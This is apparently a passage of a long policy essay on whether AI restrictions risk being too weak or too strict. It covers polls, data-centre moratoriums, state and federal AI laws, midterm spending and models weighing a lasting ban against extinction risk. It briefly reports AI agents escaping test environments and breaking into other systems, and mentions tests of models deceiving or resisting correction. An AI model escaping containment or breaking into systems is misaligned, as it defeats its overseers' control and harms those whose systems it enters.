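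| | Governments restricted it | Governments acted late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was right | CFCs | Leaded petrol, tobacco, asbestos |
| The warning was wrong | Food irradiation | A vaccine that some people wrongly linked to autism |

The treaty against CFCs shows that a successful ban isn't necessarily an overreaction. Harrison cites an estimate that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

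Some researchers believe overreaction is rare. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and agreed with the critics on only four. In about a third of the 88 the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Two of the four weren't restrictions. In 1976 the American government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return. The other two were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin and the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills germs.

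Hansen and Tickner's definition makes a false alarm very hard to find. Regulators must have acted, and later evidence must show with high confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. A rule that causes a thousand deaths to prevent one would not count, because the danger was real. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified crops as an uncertain case. They don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because critics had ignored radioactive waste and high costs, and partly because the American moratorium was only de facto. High costs are a good reason for a utility not to build a reactor, but they don't justify a government restriction. The review helps rebut the claim that most alarms are baseless, but it can't show whether governments respond to real dangers in proportion.

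For nuclear power, people can now judge the response against a long record. Nuclear power has caused few deaths per unit of electricity, and American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its chance in each trial is below 3/*n*. For these reactors, that puts the chance of a meltdown below roughly 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year.

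The same rule is far less reassuring about AI. If companies had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, it would show only that the risk was below about 3% per model, and only if the next model resembled the earlier ones. It may not, because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. No superintelligence has been built yet, so the rule can't put a useful upper limit on its risk. The past overreaction to reactors and the late response to leaded petrol are therefore both weak evidence about whether people are overreacting to AI.

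Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by testing whether existing models deceive people or resist correction, but those tests can't fully settle how a much more capable system would behave. A permanent ban would stop anyone from building the system that could prove the fear wrong, but if the fear is right, building that system could cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

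## What voters and governments are restricting now

Voters and officials are already restricting AI, though nobody can yet prove whether people are overreacting to it. By July 2026, at least 100 American towns and counties had halted the construction of data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models. Yet no federal or state law lets an official stop a company from releasing a dangerous model trained in one. Polls suggest that most voters prefer binding safety rules for the most powerful systems to either a ban or no rules at all.

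### Regulate, slow down or ban

In February 2026, well before that summer's incidents, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. This time 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

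The two results aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. But Quinnipiac asked people in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. In September, 53% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The summer's incidents seem to have changed politicians' behaviour more than public opinion, perhaps because the public was already worried.

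Poll results depend heavily on the answers pollsters offer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% said AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let people answer that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, returning to roughly its 2023 level.

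Large majorities support regulation in general. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Support is lower when the question sounds stricter. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible.

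Fewer people want to stop AI than to slow it. When a Quinnipiac poll offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tested these preferences against one another in June by giving 1,007 likely voters a series of paired options. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results.

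| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| A local data centre with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% to 38% for the data centre |

The institute's wording probably raised support for the standards. It described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, which few people would oppose, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility with users. But the wording can't easily explain why support for banning a local data centre depended so much on the alternative. The ban got 57% support when the alternative was to build the data centre under no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

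Polls show stronger opposition to superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building it. The communications firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey and defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports even more support for the bill. But the bill contains both a ban and a pause, and voters gave one answer for the whole bill, so the result doesn't show which of the two they wanted.

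Many people who seem to favour a ban attach a condition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Barnett thought developers might not meet this condition for decades, so a large majority could keep a ban in place without having wanted a permanent one.

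### How much people care

Few people vote on these opinions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction treat AI as a priority, barely more than the 6% of all voters who do.

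AI came last on a list of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI regulation, commissioned the poll for his new organisation, so he had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant.

Where extinction ranks among people's concerns about AI depends on how pollsters ask. When Quinnipiac asked about it directly, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing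 too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician of either party could therefore adopt the cause, though a legislator who ignores it risks little.

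Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks this could change quickly if people felt the harm themselves. He compares AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022 didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears it will take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

### The revolt against data centres

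People already feel the effects of data centres. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and neighbours also complain about water use, noise and exhaust from backup generators. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Some of the difference is again due to the neutral option.

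Local governments acted first because they control zoning and building permits. A council can halt construction with one vote. Most councils that did so described the halt as a pause while they wrote rules. By August, most states had at least one city or county with a moratorium (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

Some temporary moratoriums have become bans. Groton, a town in Connecticut, stopped approving data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned any larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The ban's threshold is higher than the moratorium's, but it still excludes the largest data centres, which cover several football fields. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban, the first in California (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).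 It passed by 86% to 14% and stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

State legislatures have moved more cautiously. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 47 measures they had adopted by the end of July. Sixteen placed new rules on data centres, nine cut tax breaks or other incentives, and twelve called for data collection or a study. The share of bills he tracked that offered developers incentives fell from about a third a year earlier to 11% in the newer group.

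Maine almost became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. In April its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres that need more than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because legislators would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay that had strong local support. She said she would otherwise have signed it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up a council to recommend statewide rules.

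New York went further on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for new data centres that use about 50 megawatts or more, enough electricity for some 40,000 homes. The pause lasts up to a year while officials study how data centres affect the power grid, water and air. Data centres and other large projects needing more than 12,000 megawatts in total were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

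In November, voters in eight states faced 41 local measures on data centres (Merino 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*). Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections, counted 47 such measures decided from the start of the year to 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Voters approved new restrictions in some of these 46 cases and rejected proposals that would have encouraged construction in the others. The result is remarkable even though these places aren't typical of the country, since a town rarely holds such a vote unless residents are already fighting a project.

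More restrictions followed within days. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres on 10 November, although no company had applied to build one there. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its halt until the end of June 2027. The Memphis council had already passed a 135-day moratorium by 7–5 in October, after rejecting an 18-month one in a 6–6 tie.

New York legislators thought Hochul's pause was too weak. By early December they had passed a bill to regulate data centres strictly and were sending it to her, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. If she signs it, the new rules will outlast the temporary halt because they have no end date. The halt may then have worked as intended by giving officials time to write proper standards, but the rules could also become a de facto ban if they are so demanding that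 nobody builds.

### Whether halting construction makes AI safer

Most of these restrictions have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Bernard found that many activists dislike AI itself, but that AI is almost absent from the state bills they inspired. New York's order covers large data centres whether they hold bank records or train frontier models. It is a proxy restriction, like the speed limit on supersonic aircraft. Testing its models thoroughly would not get a laboratory a permit any sooner.

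The main criticism of moratoriums, made in Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), is that they may calm a community for a while but don't reduce demand for computing power or slow projects already under way elsewhere. Brookings wants governments to use any pause to collect data on electricity and water, make developers disclose more, and negotiate benefits for residents. It also warns that longer bans could threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

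Organisers had already accepted part of this criticism but drawn the opposite conclusion. AI Now Institute, which publishes model policies for campaigners, agrees that a local halt may push construction into a district with weaker rules, so it wants larger halts. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Its *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* adds that customers across a region can pay for one town's data centre through their electricity bills, so one town can't protect them. A wider halt would also give utility regulators time to study the costs.

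The organisers have a good argument about electricity bills but a weaker one about dangerous AI, because a company can train a model far from its users. A national halt would push some construction abroad, just as a town's halt pushes it into the next county. Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium that would last until Congress passes broad AI legislation. It has gained little support in Congress, although the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee has also called for a national halt.

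Ordinary users would probably notice a shortage of data centres before the frontier laboratories did. Suppose a company plans ten large sites and local opposition stops two of them. It can still train its most advanced model at one of the other eight, but its total capacity is a fifth less than planned. It would probably protect the training, for fear of falling behind its rivals, and raise prices or limit use for its customers. A severe national shortage would slow the frontier too, since laboratories also need many chips for research, but nothing on that scale has happened yet. Bernard expects studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks to do little to slow construction, while Aton reports that the mix of local rules is adding time and expense.

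Critics on the left and right share some of these doubts. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking buildings a tempting shortcut that gives the public no more say over how AI develops. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, objects that legislators set the size limits arbitrarily and leave the underlying electricity and water problems unsolved.

The halts may still help safety campaigners indirectly. They show politicians that opposing AI companies can win votes, and they give the companies a reason to accept rules in exchange for permission to build. But so far, towns have mostly bargained over noise, water and electricity bills.

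### What binds frontier developers

California has the best-known American law aimed at catastrophic AI risks. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for hiding a danger or breaking its own published plan, but it can't stop the company from releasing the model.

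The European Union has much stronger powers than California. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could owe $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

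The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such incidents because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe could keep a dangerous model off its market but could do little about an accident during testing. A company could also refuse to sell in Europe and continue its work elsewhere.

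On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company that ignored problems its auditors found would break no law. Voters seem to want more than voluntary commitments, since those in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

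Some campaigners have turned to the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Judges seldom use consumer law to stop a whole field of research, so the suit will probably fail. If it succeeded, a court would impose one of the strictest limits anyone has proposed without any legislature having debated its exemptions or how it should end.

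### The fight over state laws

Many in the AI industry reasonably prefer one national law to 50 state laws, since a developer can't easily make a separate model for each state. But the freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 included no national safety rules. The House passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the freeze to federal broadband money, so states would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

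Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so these laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress overrode them.

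Federal preemption of state AI laws is unpopular with voters of both parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of respondents wanted states to act until Congress did, 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a freeze on state laws. Public Citizen campaigns against preemption and chose which polls to include, but the AI Policy Institute also found little support for preemption.

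By the end of October, industry lobbyists had helped keep Congress from passing national safety rules, and their opponents had stopped it from passing a law that would override state laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the three main proposals now before Congress would all let states keep stricter laws. This suggests that legislators have learned from the 99–1 vote.

### Money in the midterms

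Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future was the main fund on the industry's side. Its chief opponent was Public First, a network that received $20 million from Anthropic and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The AI industry won one prominent contest early when Bores, a leading target, lost his bid for Congress in New York. But according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the industry's funds had begun to change their tactics before November because voters in both parties resented them.

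Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI industry's largest bet of the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans it supported. Public First called the result "a crushing blow". In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries' funds together, which spent $250 million in total. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

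These losses don't prove that voters rejected the industry. Democrats won control of Congress, so funds that backed Republicans in close races would probably have lost most of those races whatever voters thought about AI. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in some important races. But voters who disliked a data centre may also have disliked high prices or the president, and election results don't show which of these reasons decided their votes.

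The industry has not lost its influence either. Most of the races it entered were for safe seats, which its candidates were always going to win, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The industry's donations to those races couldn't have changed who won, but the winners will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped them. The results probably did weaken the threat that had worried legislators most, which was that the industry could end the career of anyone who supported regulation.

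Candidates in several states blamed their defeats on having supported an unpopular data centre project, according to Data Center Watch. Whether or not they were right, other candidates will hesitate to support one.

### Which failure is nearer

The United States already restricts frontier AI too little. A company that built a dangerous model today could release it without anyone's permission. A lasting ban on AI itself is still a long way off, because no legislature has passed one and most voters prefer safety standards when pollsters offer that option. Only particular towns have adopted lasting bans on data centres.

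Restrictions on data centres have spread faster than restrictions on dangerous capabilities because they are much easier to win. Residents can see the building and read their electricity bills, and their council already has the power to refuse a permit. To restrict a dangerous capability, legislators have to define it, find people who can test for it and overcome a well-funded industry in Congress. The summer's incidents gave them a reason to try, but they still don't have local residents pressing them to limit a model's ability to help make a weapon.

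The industry's efforts to block standards should also worry people who fear a lasting ban. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred standards to a temporary ban, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. If the industry keeps blocking standards, a ban could be the only strict measure legislators have ready after an accident. The companies would then be asking voters for permission to continue. In Quinnipiac's September poll, voters said by 74% to 24% that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

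## Comparing the cost of too little restriction with the cost of too much

Most voters prefer safety standards to either extreme, but campaigners can only influence how likely each outcome is. A campaign for binding rules may also make a lasting ban more likely, so its value depends on how much it changes the chance of each outcome and how bad each failure would be.

### A rule for deciding whether to mobilise

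Suppose AI policy can end in good regulation, too little restriction or a lasting ban. Let U be the loss from too little restriction and B the loss from a lasting ban, both measured against good regulation. If a campaign lowers the chance of too little restriction by u and raises the chance of a lasting ban by b, it does more good than harm when

u × U > b × B

The numbers in this example are invented. Without the campaign, the chance of too little restriction is 60% and the chance of a lasting ban is 5%, which leaves 35% for good regulation. With the campaign, the chances are 50%, 9% and 41%. The campaign therefore lowers the chance of too little restriction by 10 percentage points (u) and raises the chance of a ban by 4 (b), so it is worth running unless the loss from a ban (B) is more than 2.5 times the loss from too little restriction (U). If each failure causes a loss of 100 units, the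 campaign reduces the expected loss from 65 to 59. If a ban causes a loss of 300 and too little restriction still causes a loss of 100, the campaign raises the expected loss from 75 to 77.

The rule doesn't include the starting chances, so Barnett's estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of a long restriction isn't enough to decide whether to campaign. A ban might be likely whatever campaigners do. The next table, which also uses invented figures, keeps the two losses fixed and changes only the campaign's effects.

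| Campaign | Fall in the chance of too little restriction | Rise in the chance of a lasting ban | Worth running unless B exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 points | 4 points | 2.5 × U |
| Allies turn it against all AI | 10 points | 10 points | 1 × U |
| Legislators would have acted anyway | 2 points | 4 points | 0.5 × U |
| Careful drafting keeps the rules narrow | 8 points | 1 point | 8 × U |

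In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett takes a view close to the one in the third row. He expects society to regulate AI heavily even without safety campaigners, because he struggles to name one technology that is clearly underregulated today. Governments took a long time to regulate leaded petrol and tobacco, which is a reason not to rely on his prediction.

A campaign could also lower both risks, if the rules it won prevented a disaster that would have frightened legislators into a ban. In that case b is negative, and the campaign is worth running however bad a ban would be. But a campaign that alarms voters and wins no effective rules makes a ban more likely without reducing the danger from AI.

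The break-even point in the table varies by a factor of 16. People's estimates of B relative to U can differ by far more, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whose lives count.

### What makes each loss large

U, the cost of too little restriction, depends mainly on how much weak rules add to the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of extinction is 5% under good regulation and 15% under weak rules, only the extra 10 percentage points count toward U. Lesser harms, such as cyberattacks, also add to it.

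The harm from too much restriction depends on what people give up and for how long. Past restrictions have done great harm, such as the estimated 1,100 early deaths a year from Germany's reactor closures, but a ban on AI that could cure common diseases might do far more. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI medicine could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million avoidable deaths. A ban that exempted medical AI would do less harm, though it might still block the more capable systems that would find the best treatments.

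### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our supercluster, a large group of galaxies, could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing over the whole future should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though this sounds like an argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of future wellbeing, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is the exchange rate he gives.

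Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, finds four assumptions behind this result:

- Twice as many resources produce twice as much value.
- Replacing everyone alive with a different population would cost nothing morally, if it happened painlessly.
- A long delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation was.
- Benefits count equally however far in the future they come.

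Barnett finds none of these overwhelmingly convincing. His most specific objection is to the assumption about delay. He asks why we should worry so much about giving AI the wrong values if thousands of years of cultural and biological change would leave a civilisation just as good by our standards. This is a good reply to anyone who would accept a delay of a million years, but a weak objection to a delay of 50 years.

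The assumption about time matters more. If someone values benefits 1% less for each year they have to wait, postponing the whole future by one year makes it worth 1% less, the same loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify one year of delay instead of ten million. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because it treats people as less important for being born later, but governments routinely discount future benefits.

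While humanity waits to launch superintelligence, it faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that matter even to people who don't discount the future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs those dangers against the one-off risk of launching. The model suggests that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher one.

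### If only people alive today count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people might die of old age before the benefits arrived. He works out that balance in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it gives people a longer expected life than never doing so when

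(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19%. If it starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, it is best to launch immediately. An early launch is often best when safety research progresses very slowly too, because people keep dying while waiting barely reduces the risk.

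These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's other assumptions. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Putting that rate in his formula gives a best delay of about 20 years in the same example, with a remaining risk of about 6%. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best delay is between nine and 20 years.

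The 97% limit also depends on how people value distant years of life. If they value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it, the limit falls to about 44%. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it rises to about 72%. Bostrom expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, ill or poor than for those who are young and comfortable.

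Many readers objected to counting only existing people, and only the length and quality of their lives. In the online discussion of the paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that this leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis, although for many people it is the main reason to fear AI.

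Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if all possible future people counted equally. That may be right, but most people's views fall between those two.

The basic comparison also doesn't account for whether anyone survives. Bostrom notes that the risk figure could instead stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as slightly better than doing nothing, since the average would be 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, which is a good reason not to treat 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

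Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Other critics noted that the paper omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Some wanted to extend lives through ordinary medical research instead. Bostrom agrees that success there would favour a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

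Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but some readers have treated it as a recommendation. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that a prominent advocate of faster AI development, who writes as Beff Jezos, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration.

### How much risk extra wealth can justify

Barnett cites an economic model by Charles Jones of Stanford as a sign that people might accept a surprisingly high risk of extinction to get AI sooner. The result depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He stresses that he made up the risk figures for illustration.

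In this model, people should keep using AI as long as another year's growth is worth more to them than the added risk to their lives. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. At 10% growth and 1% risk, it makes sense to continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. As people get richer, they gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying, so they eventually reach that point, and the table shows how soon.

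| Value of each doubling of consumption | Best time to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is to stop at once, because a year's growth is then only five times the yearly risk and Americans already value a year of life at six times their consumption. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so in the middle case someone living on half the average American's consumption would still choose to continue.

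Even unlimited wealth might justify only a modest risk of extinction. In the middle case, an average American's wellbeing could never rise by more than a sixth, so the acceptable risk would be at most one in seven. Longer life is different, because people can weigh years gained directly against years lost. Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes. The case for accepting a high risk therefore rests mostly on medicine rather than wealth, and a ban that exempted effective medical AI would preserve much of the benefit that a broader ban would lose.

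Jones's basic model doesn't allow for the possibility that safety research during a pause could make AI less dangerous. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include it. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases in which a temporary pause was the best choice.

### Putting these values into the rule

We can apply these assumptions to the original example, in which the campaign lowers the chance of too little restriction by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a lasting ban by 4. For simplicity, we assume that too little restriction matters only because it adds to the chance of extinction, and that good regulation would deliver AI's benefits promptly. The last column shows how much too little restriction must add to the chance of extinction for the campaign to be worth running.

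| Whose lives count | What a lasting ban costs | Added chance of extinction needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Everyone loses 1,360 years of life | 39% |
| People alive now | Everyone loses 20 years of life | 13% |
| People alive now | One person in five dies before the ban ends and loses 1,360 years | 8% |
| Future generations too | A 50-year delay in a billion-year future | 0.000002% |
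| Future generations too | A 5% chance that another danger destroys humanity during the ban | 2% |
| Future generations too | A 10% chance that the ban never ends | 4% |

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they could support the campaign on any of these assumptions. Someone who thought weak rules added only one percentage point would reject it in every row except the fourth. If weak rules added 10 points, the campaign would be worth running in the last four rows but not in the first two, so its value depends on what AI medicine can do and how long the ban would last.

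If a ban only delays AI, counting future generations makes the campaign look almost certainly worthwhile. The case is much closer if a ban also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers or might never end. A risk of only about 0.1% a year adds up to a 5% chance of disaster over 50 years, and nobody can confidently rule out an annual risk that small. People with the same moral views can therefore disagree about whether to mobilise.

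### Whether a ban can be undone

Nobody can reverse extinction, but a later government can repeal a ban. If too little restriction and too much seem equally harmful, that is a good reason to risk too much, especially since people will probably know more about AI in ten years. But governments have taken decades to start relaxing their restrictions on nuclear reactors and supersonic flight, and repeal doesn't restore dismantled plants or lost skills.

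Repealing a ban can't help people who died while it was in force. Even a ten-year ban may last too long for a patient whose disease AI could have cured. The argument that bans are reversible is therefore much stronger for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future than for people who care mainly about those alive today.

A ban might become permanent, which could harm humanity as a whole. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent failure to develop superintelligence could meet that definition without killing anyone. Barnett thinks it certainly would, and he finds it paradoxical that people who fear existential catastrophe might campaign for a policy that could cause one. He doesn't consider a permanent ban especially plausible, but he suggests people living under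 a stable world government might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable.

In the example, if weak rules added 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction, the campaign would do more harm than good to the long-term future only if a ban had more than a 25% chance of lasting forever, leaving aside other dangers during the wait. The restrictions on reactors, supersonic aircraft and modified crops are not good evidence for a chance that high, because each left some countries free to continue, and several governments have since relaxed their rules. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone want a ban enforced worldwide. If enforcement worked, that ban would be harder to undo, because no country could continue and show the others what they were missing.

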